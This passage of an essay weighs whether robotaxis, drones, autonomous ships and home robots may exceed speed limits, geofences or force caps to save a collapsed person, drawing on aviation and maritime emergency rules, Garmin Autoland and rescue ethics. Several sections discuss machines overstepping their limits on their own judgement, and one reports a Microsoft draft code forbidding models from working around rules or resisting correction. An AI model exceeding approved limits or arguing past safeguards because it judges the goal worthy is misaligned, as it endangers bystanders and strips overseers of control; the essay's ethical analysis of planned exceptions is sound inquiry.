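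Minutes matter much less for a stroke patient on the way to hospital. Arriving 2.8 minutes sooner gives a patient who gets the clot-dissolving drug about five more days of healthy life, but only 18% of Wham and colleagues' patients got it, so the average gain is about 22 hours. If each person killed in a crash loses 40 years of life, the added risk under the fourth-power rule takes away an average of a little under an hour of life per trip. The average gain from speeding is still about 24 times the average loss.

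James Pipe drove at 106 mph because of a boy's torn ligament, and the minutes he saved made no difference to the boy's survival. The only benefit of speeding was to spare the boy some pain, and it increased the risk of a crash.

### How far to trust the result

The conclusion in the defibrillator case holds under almost any correction to the crash figures, but the stroke case is more sensitive to them. If the exponent is 5.5 instead of 4, and the wake effect causes five times as many deaths as direct crashes, the factor of 24 falls to a little over 2. A taxi without a siren might cause less of a wake effect than an ambulance, but it would also give other drivers less warning.

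Speeding also causes injuries. Graham and colleagues cite an average of 1,400 injury crashes a year involving ambulances between 2007 and 2011. At that rate, and with an exponent of 3.9, speeding would add about 120 injury crashes per million trips. That is trivial compared with 79,000 lives, but not compared with 22 hours of healthy life per patient if many of the injuries are lasting.

The time saved is also a best case, because it assumes 65 km/h all the way on an empty road with green lights. In traffic like London's, a taxi might speed for a few hundred metres and then wait longer at the next red light, adding risk without saving time.

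A bigger worry is that all the multipliers come from human drivers. For software that its maker has never tested above 50 km/h, the true multiplier could be 3 or 30. The stroke case would break even at a multiplier of about 46.

The calculation also assumes the diagnosis is correct. If the passenger is only asleep, a faster trip adds risk for everyone on the route without helping the passenger, so the case for speeding depends heavily on how often the alarm is false.

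Finally, it assumes that no faster help is available, which is often untrue in a city. If an ambulance can reach a patient in cardiac arrest in six minutes, a taxi that speeds to hospital in nine minutes instead of twelve still delays the first defibrillator shock by at least three minutes.

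## How do aviation, drone and shipping rules allow departures in an emergency?

Road law gives emergency privileges mostly to certain vehicles doing certain work, while aviation and shipping law gives them to the person in command. A pilot or a ship's master may depart from some rules when danger is immediate, under clauses of only a sentence or two that don't list which emergencies qualify. This works because the person in command is trained, can see what is happening and has to answer for the decision. When nobody is in command, there is no such judgement to rely on, and regulators of aircraft, drones and ships have dealt with that gap in different ways.

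### A pilot's emergency authority

The American rule, eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in Part 91, the general operating rules for aircraft, "to the extent required to meet that emergency". If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for a written report afterwards, the pilot must send one.

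The permission is broad, but it lasts only as long as the emergency requires. A pilot who drops below a minimum altitude to escape icing can't stay there for convenience once the ice has gone. The rule doesn't define "emergency", so a passenger's heart attack could probably count if a quicker route to an airport might save them.

A pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must also tell the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a chapter of its manual for pilots. The call has much the same purpose as a siren but works better, because a controller can move other aircraft before they get close.

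In Section 91.3, lawmakers approved the pilot's discretion in advance but not the specific action the pilot takes, so the rule is not a planned exception in the sense that matters for robots and taxis. If a regulator applied the same clause to driving software, the software could exceed limits on its own judgement.

### An aircraft that lands itself

Garmin's Autoland system, which can land a small aircraft when the pilot can't, is much closer to a planned exception. A pilot or passenger can start it with a red button, and it starts automatically if the cabin loses pressure or the system detects that the pilot is incapacitated, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. It then selects a suitable airport, flies there, broadcasts its position and intentions by radio, and lands. A pilot who is able to fly can switch it off at any time.

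Autoland needs separate approval for each aircraft model. The FAA first certified it in 2020 for the Piper M600, the Cirrus Vision Jet and the Daher TBM 940. It is now approved for eight models and installed on more than 1,700 aircraft.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there. McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* gives the same account of what triggered Autoland. The FAA said the pilot had also lost communication with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland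 system in 1st use* (2025).

The emergency was real, but the automated radio call wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation" when both pilots were conscious. The error did little harm, because controllers need to clear a runway whether the pilots are unconscious or busy. A taxi that reported a cardiac arrest when its passenger was having a seizure could do more harm, because the dispatcher might tell bystanders to start chest compressions.

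The pilots could have taken over but left Autoland engaged and monitored it. Their company's chief executive explained that they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, didn't know why the pressure had failed, and were relying on their authority under section 91.3. They also left it engaged because they couldn't take back just one task, such as the radio, while it kept flying. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* also mentions some initial confusion.

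The flight is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft safely in bad conditions. It is weaker evidence that Autoland can do so when the pilots are incapacitated, the case it was mainly built for, because two healthy pilots were ready to step in throughout. If both had been unconscious, nobody aboard could have exercised the authority in section 91.3. The aircraft would still have left its assigned route, and only the FAA's earlier approval of the system could have justified this.

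A self-driving car in difficulty reaches its minimal risk condition by stopping. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so Garmin's engineers designed Autoland to reach a place where people can help. A taxi company could similarly design its self-driving cars to take a collapsed passenger to a hospital. But Autoland departs from traffic clearances while flying the aircraft within its normal capabilities, so it is not a precedent for driving a car faster than anyone has tested it.

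### Drones and emergencies on the ground

eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives the remote pilot of a small drone nearly the same authority as section 91.3. The remote pilot may deviate from any rule in Part 107, the American rules for small drones, to the extent necessary to meet an in-flight emergency, and must report on request. If a helicopter appears unexpectedly, the remote pilot can climb above the usual height limit to avoid it.

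A cardiac arrest two kilometres away fits the clause badly, because the emergency is on the ground and began before take-off, and the drone is working normally. A remote pilot who launched intending to break a rule would have trouble claiming to be responding to an in-flight emergency. The clause seems to protect the flight and the people it might endanger, rather than the purpose of the flight.

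Longer flights also raise the problem of who holds the authority. The FAA has proposed new rules, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the agency had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which was still under review on 3 December. Under the proposal, drone crews wouldn't need pilot certificates. According to NAAA, the trade association for agricultural aviation, each operator would instead have an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and a flight coordinator to oversee individual aircraft.

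The coordinator would give high-level commands through an automated system rather than fly the drone directly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports objections that this removes human intervention as a backstop. Under this arrangement, nobody would have quite the role that section 107.21 gives emergency authority to. A coordinator who can choose a landing site but can't steer could use only the departures that engineers had already built into the software, so planned exceptions may be the only workable kind for such drones.

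### Permission for rescuers

American rescuers can get permission before they fly, so they don't have to rely on the emergency clause. Most flights beyond the operator's sight currently need an individual waiver, but *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, expects the new rules to remove that requirement for qualified operators. For urgent missions such as fires and searches, responders can ask the FAA's operations staff to approve a flight that the ordinary rules would forbid, through an expedited process called "special governmental interest". The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) describes improvements that give first responders faster access during critical events.

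Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that the FAA wants to replace case-by-case relief from its rules with "clear, scalable regulatory pathways". Its proposal for drone flights beyond the operator's sight drew more than 3,000 comments, and another 800 when the FAA reopened the comment period, many of them from public safety bodies. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, lower-risk operations, including some in the "civic interest", could use a permit that the FAA can issue quickly. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate and a more thorough review.

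The FAA (2026) has also proposed new areas that drones must stay out of. Nobody could fly a drone in such an area contrary to its restrictions unless another part of the same rules permitted the flight. Here too, operators would need somebody else's permission, even if they believed the mission was urgent.

The EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, doesn't apply to aircraft on police, firefighting, search and rescue or similar work that a member state controls in the public interest. The state must still ensure that these flights are carried out with due regard for the law's safety objectives, a condition similar to the one on ambulance drivers. The law doesn't list medical flights by name, so a company that flies defibrillators for a health service shouldn't assume that it is exempt. But the EU's rules of the air allow national authorities to exempt medical flights from particular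 requirements, so the company could ask for an exemption.

### How DJI unlocked its geofences

Legal permission to cross a boundary is no use if the drone's software still blocks the flight. For years DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, stored a map of sensitive places in its products. In some zones, pilots with verified accounts could unlock the drone themselves. Around major airports and other highly sensitive sites, they had to send DJI evidence of official permission, and staff then unlocked a particular drone for a specific area and period.

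That was a planned exception with sensible limits, but it required a manufacturer's approval for flights that a regulator had already approved. A fire crew with the FAA's permission to fly could still have to wait for DJI.

In January 2025 DJI dropped the system for its American customers. It replaced its own map with FAA data and turned the former no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones", where the app shows a warning that the pilot can dismiss before flying on. DJI argued that the operator, who is legally responsible, should make the decision. It had already made a similar change in much of Europe.

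The change removed both a delay for rescuers and a barrier for careless hobbyists. Days earlier, a hobby drone had struck a firefighting aircraft over the Los Angeles wildfires and put it out of service. Keeping hobby drones out of an emergency area can also save lives, and the time-limited unlock at least distinguished rescue flights from hobby flights.

Replacing a barrier with a warning also works only if somebody reads the warning. A drone that flies itself has no pilot, so its software would have to either treat the warning as a barrier or ignore it.

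### Defibrillator drones in fixed areas

The best evidence on medical drones comes from western Sweden, where researchers sent drones with defibrillators to suspected cardiac arrests alongside ambulances. The drones flew from fixed hangars and beyond their operators' sight. The Swedish aviation authority had approved the flight areas beforehand, so no drone had to cross a boundary autonomously. In controlled airspace, the operators also coordinated with air traffic control.

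Schierbeck and colleagues reported a year of drone flights in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023. Of 211 suspected cardiac arrests, the team sent a drone to 72 and delivered a defibrillator in 58. The drone arrived before the ambulance in 37 of the 55 cases with arrival times for both, by a median of 3 minutes 14 seconds. If each minute's delay cuts the chance of survival by 6%, as Dutch researchers found, a delay of that length would reduce a patient's chance of survival by a little under a fifth.

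But a delivered defibrillator helps only if a bystander uses it. Of the 37 patients whom the drone reached first, only 18 had had a cardiac arrest, and bystanders attached the device to six of them. Two of the six needed a shock and received it, and one of them was alive 30 days later. At this stage, better phone instructions might do more good than permission to fly further.

The drone still cannot reach a patient a few hundred metres outside the approved area, but it is better to move the boundary in advance than to let the drone cross it. The operator can survey the extra ground, ask for a larger area or put another hangar nearby. A drone that crosses unannounced could meet a rescue helicopter, the aircraft most likely to be heading for the same patient.

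Ryan reports that the American proposal would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones, except near airports and over the most densely populated areas. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft will communicate and avoid collisions. Until regulators close those gaps, a drone's operating boundary may protect people who have no other way of knowing the drone is there.

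### Departing from the rules at sea

The international collision regulations of 1972, known as COLREG, are unusual because they make the exception part of the duty to obey. Rule 2 requires mariners to take account of special circumstances that may make a departure from the rules "necessary to avoid immediate danger". Under the same rule, following the regulations doesn't excuse a failure to take the precautions that good seamanship requires.

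When two ships are on crossing courses, one must give way, and the other must normally keep its course and speed so that its movements are predictable. If the first ship fails to turn, the second may act, and it must act once the first can no longer avoid a collision alone. The first ship's failure to give way would not excuse a master who held course into a collision.

Obeying the rules is therefore not always enough to avoid liability at sea, though it usually is for a taxi company that keeps to the speed limit. But Rule 2 is about dangers to navigation, mainly collisions, so a ship hurrying towards a sinking yacht can't ignore the collision rules just because people are drowning.

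### The duty to rescue at sea

The law of the sea imposes a general duty to rescue strangers, unlike the law on land in England and most American states. The preamble to the *1979 International Convention on Maritime Search and Rescue* (1979) notes that several treaties attach great importance to helping people in distress. One of them, the Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS), requires a master who learns that people are in distress, and whose ship is able to help, to go to them "with all speed". The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adds that the master need not put the ship, crew or passengers in serious danger.

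A master who decides not to go and help must record the reason in the ship's log, whereas in aviation a pilot may have to explain a departure from the rules. SOLAS also forbids a ship's owner to prevent the master from making any decision the master judges necessary to save life. An owner's schedule or fuel budget therefore can't override the duty to help, but a taxi company can keep its cars out of a district for any reason.

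### A rescue by a ship without a crew

In June 2025 the safety committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, decided that uncrewed ships should be capable of assisting people in distress (Marine Link, *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities*, 2025). Otherwise, operators could easily claim that a cargo ship with nobody aboard isn't able to help. The IMO (2026) announced the adoption of its first code for autonomous ships on 21 May 2026. The code applies to cargo ships from 1 July 2026. It is voluntary for now, so that states can try it out before work begins on a binding version (Cyprus Mail, *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code*, 2026).

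PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* notes that a human master retains overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board. Under the chapter on search and rescue in the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, the master should meet the ordinary SOLAS duty, using a plan written for that ship. The ship's rescue equipment should be safe to use without a crew. Survivors should have somewhere safe to stay until they reach land, and a way to talk to the remote operations centre.

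These provisions suit survivors who can still climb a ladder to the shelter and call the centre. Someone unconscious in cold water can't do that, and a crew would normally have launched a boat or sent a person down to fetch them. The code sets a goal for the equipment but doesn't prescribe a device, so each designer will have to show how far the ship can help a casualty who can do nothing.

A person still decides whether to divert. The navigation system should alert the master when circumstances call for a change to the voyage plan, and it shouldn't use a modified plan until the master approves it. The code also requires a simple, independent way to override the automated navigation. "Override" here means that a person takes control from the machine, which is almost the opposite of an emergency override that lets a machine exceed a limit.

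All this depends on the link to shore. Under the code, the link should survive any single failure, and there should be measures for losing it, such as entering a predefined fallback state. But a ship that detects a life raft after losing the link can't get a new plan from the master. Unless the designers have provided for that situation, the ship may sail past or wait.

Each autonomous ship also has an "operational envelope", which describes its capabilities and limitations and works much like a taxi's operational design domain (ODD). The chapter on search and rescue doesn't permit the ship to leave the envelope to reach someone. The code defines exceeding the ship's capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident as an "unsafe state". The duty to rescue thus changes where the ship goes and what it carries, but not its technical limits.

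One weakness of the code is that a national authority can agree to waive chapters in the part that contains search and rescue, depending on how the ship will operate. The master's duty under SOLAS would remain, but the ship might lack the equipment to fulfil it. On the other hand, danger to the crew is one of the best reasons for staying away from a rescue, and it doesn't apply to a ship with no crew. A master can send such a ship into weather that would have endangered twenty sailors, and the main risks are damage to the ship and its cargo, a spill or a collision.

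### Where roads and homes differ

In all three fields, regulators rely on an identifiable person, who may depart from a rule only as far as the danger requires. They expect other traffic to be told where possible. When no such person is available, they rely on preparation made in advance. The FAA approves a landing system for a model of aircraft, and the IMO asks for a rescue plan for a particular ship. Neither has simply transferred the pilot's or master's discretion to software. A robotaxi company that wanted to copy aviation should therefore use Autoland as its model rather than section 91.3.

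Roads leave much less margin for error than the air or sea. Controllers can keep other aircraft kilometres away from one in trouble, and ships usually have room to turn, but a taxi may be two metres from a child stepping off a kerb, who can't be warned by radio. Breaking a rule in an emergency in the air also mostly protects the people aboard, and often those below, from a danger they already share, while a taxi speeding to hospital puts new risk on people who had no part in the emergency.

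Distance from other help also matters. The duty to help at sea is strong because the nearest ship may be the only one that can arrive in time, and no ambulance can reach a pilot at 23,000 feet. In a city, an ambulance with people who can treat the patient is often minutes away. If a driverless car is on an empty rural road at night with a badly bleeding passenger and no ambulance within half an hour, its situation is more like the ship's than like that of the same car in central London.

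Aviation can also tolerate an all-or-nothing system because the system is used so rarely. Autoland had been in service for five years before its first use in a real emergency. Robotaxi companies in a single American city deal with unresponsive passengers every week, nearly all of them asleep, so a simple trigger such as a red button or a single sensor reading would start far more unnecessary journeys.

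Household robots are even further from what these rules cover. They have no controller to warn others and often no trained person watching. A robot that gives chest compressions exceeds its limits by pressing hard on a person's body, and permission to change a route or an altitude offers little guidance on that. The closest parallel is the survivor in the water who can't climb the ladder. Even at sea, where the duty to help is strongest, the IMO has left each ship's designers to work out how a machine should handle a person who can't help themselves.

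## Does saving one person in view justify added risk to others?

It can, if the patient will probably die without help, the help is likely to work and the added risk to each stranger is tiny. Taking a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest can meet those conditions if no other help is closer, because speeding would then save thousands of lives for each person it killed. But saving more lives than are lost doesn't settle the moral question, because the people who might die in a crash are not the patients who benefit, and nobody has asked for their consent.

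Philosophers and economists distinguish between identified and statistical lives. An identified life is that of a known person in danger, such as a passenger a remote assistant can see slumped on the back seat. A statistical life is that of someone a policy will save or kill but nobody can name in advance, such as the cyclist who will be hit by one speeding taxi in several hundred thousand. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the public would send plenty of money for one little girl's operation, but few people would react to news that a lack of tax revenue was causing slightly more preventable deaths in hospitals.

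### The rule of rescue

Albert Jonsen, an American medical ethicist, saw the same pattern in a group assessing a life-saving technology. The group backed the technology even though the evidence suggested that it cost too much for the good it did. *Bentham in a box* (Jonsen, 1986) calls the obstacle to acting on such evidence the "rule of rescue", the duty people feel to save an identifiable person from death even when the same effort would do more good elsewhere. Jonsen thought this feeling had great moral significance but could grow into a compulsion "more instinctive than rational".

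Saving a person in view can lead to more deaths overall. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* cites an estimate that a health budget would buy 10 years of healthy life if spent on kidney dialysis and 1,197 if spent on anti-smoking campaigns. Yet everyone who needs dialysis gets it. Cookson, Tsuchiya and McCabe, in *Public health care resource allocation and the rule of rescue*, describe how this conflict makes it hard for officials to decide whether to pay for costly new cancer drugs.

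Many philosophers think the rule is a mistake. *Catering to Mistaken Morals* (2012) calls it "completely insane" to use resources on trapped miners if the same resources would have saved more people, for example by preventing traffic accidents. Tony Hope, a medical ethicist at Oxford, considers six reasons for giving identifiable patients priority and rejects them all.

In *The rule of rescue* (2003), John McKie and Jeff Richardson partly defend giving priority to the person in view. They argue that a rescue also strengthens everyone's belief that they live in a community that values life, and that a utilitarian, who judges actions by their total effect on well-being, should count that benefit. But they also raise a fairness objection, that being identifiable doesn't seem to be a morally relevant reason for treating one person better than another. In an earlier working paper, also titled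 *The Rule of Rescue*, Richardson and McKie (2000) argued that neglecting anonymous people is worse when media coverage has manufactured the demand for a rescue.

The fairness objection also arises in practice in British healthcare, where panels can fund a drug for one exceptional patient at a consultant's request. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations* describes a hypothetical panel that approves a drug for a patient it has met. A week later, it refuses the same drug to a medically identical patient because nobody on the panel has met that patient. A taxi company would be equally unfair if its remote assistants authorised speeding for passengers whose faces they could see but refused it for passengers who had slumped out of the camera's view.

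The same paper suggests that identifiability matters only as a proxy for how much danger a person is in. A passenger in cardiac arrest will almost certainly die without help, so they have a strong claim to it whether or not anyone is watching. A passenger with an undetected brain bleed has much the same claim. On this view, a company has a duty to look for people at high risk, as doctors do when they screen for disease, as well as to respond to those visibly in distress.

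Most people do seem to care how risk is distributed. The paper describes studies in which people worried more about a vaccine if only 10% of the population was susceptible to its side effects than if everyone was, although about a thousand people would die either way. Overriding a speed limit shifts risk in the direction these people prefer, from one person who carries nearly all of it to many who each carry very little.

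Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein reported a similar preference but were reluctant to base policy on it, because the size of the group at risk often depends on how someone describes it. The group could be a city's million inhabitants or the dozen people who will use the crossing outside the hospital in the next two minutes. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations* responds that an estimate of each person's risk should reflect everything known about them. A company that followed this advice would have to estimate the risk to people at that crossing separately from the risk to the rest of the city, particularly for those who cross slowly.

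### Easy rescue

The debate about the rule of rescue is mainly about spending. A health service that pays for one patient's drug leaves other patients without help, but doesn't injure them. For deciding whether a machine should help when doing so endangers others, a useful first case is one in which helping requires almost no sacrifice.

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer describes a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by ought to wade in and save the child, even though it would ruin their clothes. Singer concludes from the case that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to, even if the person in danger is on the other side of the world. Many people who find this principle too demanding still accept a duty of easy rescue, which requires someone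 to prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice.

Much of what a taxi company can do for a collapsed passenger is easy rescue. It can watch the cabin, call an ambulance, unlock the doors and send the car to a hospital inside its operational design domain (ODD). These measures cost some money and may delay other customers.

The passer-by at the pond ruins their own clothes, but a company whose taxi speeds puts other people on the road at risk. The duty of easy rescue doesn't cover that risk, because it concerns what rescuers must give up themselves. Singer's broader principle might cover it, because it counts sacrifices by anyone, and a chance of a few in a million that somebody dies is not comparable to a patient's near-certain death.

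The philosopher Fiona Woollard argues that people who are personally involved in an emergency must make larger sacrifices than others. In Woollard's view, someone can be involved by being physically near, being the only person who can help or personally encountering the victim. *Rescue and personal involvement* replies that Woollard's examples mix these factors with others that could explain our reactions. For the first few minutes after a passenger collapses, the taxi company may well be the only one that can help. If Woollard is right, it must then be ready to make a substantial sacrifice, such as taking several cars out of service. But being involved doesn't entitle the company to put pedestrians at greater risk.

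### What the patient gains and the strangers risk

Suppose somebody has a defibrillator in their car and learns that a friend has collapsed 10 km away, with no ambulance free. The roads are nearly empty, and there is no time to ask permission or look for a better plan. Few people would blame this driver for doing 65 km/h where the limit is 50, and many would think badly of a driver who kept to 50. It seems odd to build a machine that can't speed in a situation where a decent person would.

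People also impose such risks on each other for far weaker reasons. Anyone who drives 10 km to a cinema slightly endangers everyone on the route, and nobody thinks the driver needs their consent. If seeing a film can justify that risk, saving a life should be able to justify two or three times as much.

The main objection is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Philippa Foot illustrates the difference with two cases in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984). In the first, rescuers hurrying in a jeep to save five people from the tide have to leave behind one person who needs help elsewhere. In the second, one person is stuck on a narrow track, in no danger until the jeep comes, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over that person. Nearly everyone thinks the rescuers may drive on in the first case but must stop in the second, even though the numbers are the same.

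A pedestrian along the route to the hospital is in a similar position, except that the taxi will almost certainly miss them. If the objection ruled out any action that might kill someone, it would also rule out ambulances and driving to the cinema. A more plausible version gives extra weight to deaths that the rescuer causes. Even if each of those deaths counted a thousand times as much as a death the rescuer failed to prevent, the expected benefit of speeding a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest would still outweigh the expected harm. But for a stroke patient being driven to the hospital, the expected gain was only about 24 times the loss, so a weight of 25 would reverse the result.

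The strangers can also complain that they get nothing in return. Drivers and pedestrians accept the ordinary dangers of traffic partly because they use the roads too, and because speed limits keep those dangers to a level their community has chosen politically. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A risk can pass this test without every pedestrian's consent, but not merely because its total benefits outweigh its total harms.

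Whether an override passes Hansson's test depends on who can use it. If robotaxis take defibrillators to anyone who collapses, a pedestrian put at risk on the route could later need the same help. If the override is only for paying passengers, people who can't afford taxis bear the risk without the benefit. People who live beside a hospital would also be exposed far more often than people in a quiet suburb, since many of the trips would end on their street.

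Chest compressions raise few of these problems, because the patient is the one who may be hurt. An unconscious person can't consent, but doctors treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would want to live, unless they have said otherwise. The owner of a home robot could tell it in advance whether they want compressions. A visitor who collapses won't have made that choice, so the robot's makers would have to rely on the doctors' assumption.

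### Judging a risk before or after the harm

Contractualists deny that a large enough total benefit can justify any act whatsoever. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. To apply this test, Scanlon compares individual objections instead of adding them up, so a million mild headaches can't outweigh one person's death. But contractualists disagree about what a person exposed to a risk may object to.

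On the *ex ante* view, people may object to a principle only because of how it affects their prospects before the outcome is known. Suppose a thousand people are on or beside the route of the 10 km trip. If speeding adds 2.6 deaths per million trips and each person killed loses 40 years of life, each of the thousand loses about three seconds of life expectancy on average. The patient who needs the defibrillator gains about eight percentage points in their chance of survival. No stranger's objection is nearly as strong as the patient's, so the trip is permissible. The same is true for the average stroke patient, who gains about 22 hours of healthy life.

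On the *ex post* view, the person who is harmed may object to the harm itself, and the objection is no weaker because the harm was unlikely. A million trips will leave a few victims, each of whom can object to having lost their life. Patients who would have died without the defibrillator have an equally serious objection to a ban on speeding. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equally strong objections, which would favour the far more numerous patients. A victim might answer that there is no tie, because being killed gives them a stronger complaint than not being saved.

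The two views differ on speeding for stroke patients. If each patient gains only a few days, the *ex post* view rules out speeding however many patients there are, because no one patient's few days can outweigh a cyclist's remaining decades. The answer is less clear if a few days is only the average and a small number of patients avoid a lasting disability, because those patients would have much stronger objections to keeping to the speed limit.

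Critics of the *ex post* view point out that it seems to forbid most of ordinary life. Almost any common activity, including driving to the cinema, will eventually kill someone, and that person's objection will be stronger than anyone's interest in seeing a film. Scanlon has since moved away from judging risks this way.

The *ex ante* view has the opposite weakness, because it can permit terrible treatment as long as nobody knows in advance who will suffer it. Suppose a lottery will choose one person for a fatal medical experiment that will save many others. Before the draw, the lottery improves everyone's prospects, so on this view no one has an objection. Johann Frick, who defends the *ex ante* view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), responds that when a plan has several steps, the people carrying it out must be able to justify each step to everyone when they take it. The experiment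 fails this test because, after the draw, nobody can justify the next step to the person chosen.

Under Frick's test, the company can justify the extra speed to everyone on the route when the taxi sets off, because each person's risk is minute. If a cyclist then swerves into the taxi's path, that cyclist's risk is no longer minute, and the company couldn't justify failing to brake. An emergency override may therefore raise the permitted speed, but it should not change the duty to avoid collisions, even if braking delays help for the patient.

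### When nobody has collapsed yet

Engineers write a planned exception months or years before anyone needs it. At that point the patient and the cyclist are both statistical lives, because nobody knows who either will be. If the rule of rescue depends on an identified person, it seems not to apply at the only time people make the decision.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out the override. The defibrillator case never relied on the rule of rescue, because speeding saves far more lives than it takes even if all of them are statistical. The argument shows only that the patient should get no extra weight. The objection about killing and letting die still stands, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone is identified. It also applies to designers, since a designer who approves a risk after long thought is at least as responsible for it as a driver who takes it in a panic.

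Moving the decision to the design stage can also strengthen the case for an override. Before anybody has collapsed, each resident of a city has some chance of being the patient and some chance of being the person hit. In the defibrillator case, the expected gain is so large that almost every resident would be safer with the override and could accept it out of self-interest, even those much more likely to be on a bicycle than in cardiac arrest. The net gain is much smaller for strokes, and a keen young cyclist with a very low risk of stroke might be worse off.

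A designer also has options that a rescuer doesn't. The money needed to develop and test an override could instead buy a defibrillator for every taxi or pay for more remote assistants. Those measures might save as many people without endangering anyone. People who follow the rule of rescue tend to overlook such comparisons, because in an emergency it is too late to buy equipment.

The usual reply is that when the emergency comes, there will be a real person in the car. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations* quotes David Hadorn, who studied the failure of a plan in Oregon to ration healthcare strictly by cost-effectiveness. Hadorn concluded that people "cannot stand idly by" when an identified person is visibly in danger and somebody could save them. A remote assistant might have to watch a passenger die while the car waited at its geofence, and the family might later see the recording. McKie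 and Richardson's point about community also applies. If people learn that the machines around them will let a person die to stay within a limit, they may feel that their community cares less about them.

A designer should count that as a real drawback. But people would also be horrified by a recording of a robotaxi killing a child on a crossing while speeding to hospital with a passenger who turned out to be asleep. The crash would turn the child from a statistical life into an identifiable person. A policy designed to look humane on video could easily favour the passenger, because the camera is inside the car.

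A machine can also avoid standing by without exceeding its limits. A taxi can stop beside people who can help, open its doors, sound its horn and connect the remote assistant to the nearest bystander. A home robot can call an ambulance and unlock the front door. The reply is therefore a strong argument for requiring machines to do something, but a weaker one for letting them exceed a limit when they could help within it.

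### The case for fixed limits

People rely on machines to behave as expected. A worker reaches past a robot arm because it has never moved faster than a certain speed. If any taxi might be doing 65 in a 50 zone, a careful pedestrian has to allow for that speed from every taxi.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives a more general argument in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule is a generalisation that serves a purpose, and in some cases it will serve that purpose badly. For example, a restaurant bans dogs so that its customers can eat in peace, but the ban also keeps out quiet dogs and does nothing about noisy customers. A waiter who admits every dog that seems quiet is judging each dog by the rule's purpose instead of applying the rule. That would seem better when the dog is in fact quiet, but the results will be only as good as the waiter's judgement of dogs.

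Following a rule means accepting the wrong result in some cases to avoid the errors people make when they decide for themselves. This is worthwhile when those errors are frequent or very harmful. Errors may be both when driving software has to determine whether a stranger is dying, particularly if a whole fleet runs the same software.

Schauer also points out that the person who makes a rule can have good reasons to want it followed even when the person following it has good reasons to break it. A human driver who is sure that a patient will die has to act against their own judgement to stay at 50. Software can follow the limit without this conflict, which reduces the moral burden of obeying, but the limit harms the patient just as much.

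Microsoft has made a similar choice for its AI models. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct whose overriding aim is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Under the draft, a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). *微软 AI 行为准则* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that models may not widen their own tasks or resist correction, and that Microsoft is willing to give up some capability and autonomy for safety and control. The company has not yet used the draft in training, but plans to publish a revised version by the end of the year to guide the models it develops from 2027.

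If a model trained on this code controlled a home robot whose force cap prevented effective chest compressions, the model would have to obey the cap and get help in other ways, and the person could die. One argument for accepting such deaths is that a model able to argue its way past a safeguard for a good purpose could do the same for a bad one, or for a purpose it had misunderstood. But the draft doesn't rule out planned exceptions. Yang reports that business customers may configure a model's behaviour within safety limits that nobody can override. A first-aid setting that people had approved and tested beforehand would be part of the robot's rules, so using it wouldn't bypass them.

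### When keeping a limit defeats its purpose

Sometimes a machine that keeps to a limit causes the harm the limit is meant to prevent. For example, a limit on a robot's force protects people from injury. If someone has no pulse, that limit may prevent broken ribs, but the person will die because the robot can't press hard enough for CPR.

Stopping can fail in the same way. Suppose smoke from a fire fills a tunnel and puts a taxi outside its ODD. The taxi is supposed to stop because stopping normally lowers the risk to the people in and around it. In the tunnel, stopping could leave the passengers to suffocate. Driving slowly towards the exit would take the taxi further beyond the conditions its makers tested, but it would serve the rule's purpose of lowering risk much better.

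A speed limit is harder to set aside on these grounds. It exists mainly to protect people from the car, which is no less dangerous to them when it carries a patient. Keeping to the limit may sacrifice the patient's interests, but it still serves that purpose. Exceeding it has to be justified by arguing that the patient's need outweighs the risk to strangers, which is more controversial than arguing that the rule fails to serve its purpose. The same is true of most trips outside an ODD, because the evidence that the vehicle is safe there will be missing whether or not somebody is ill.

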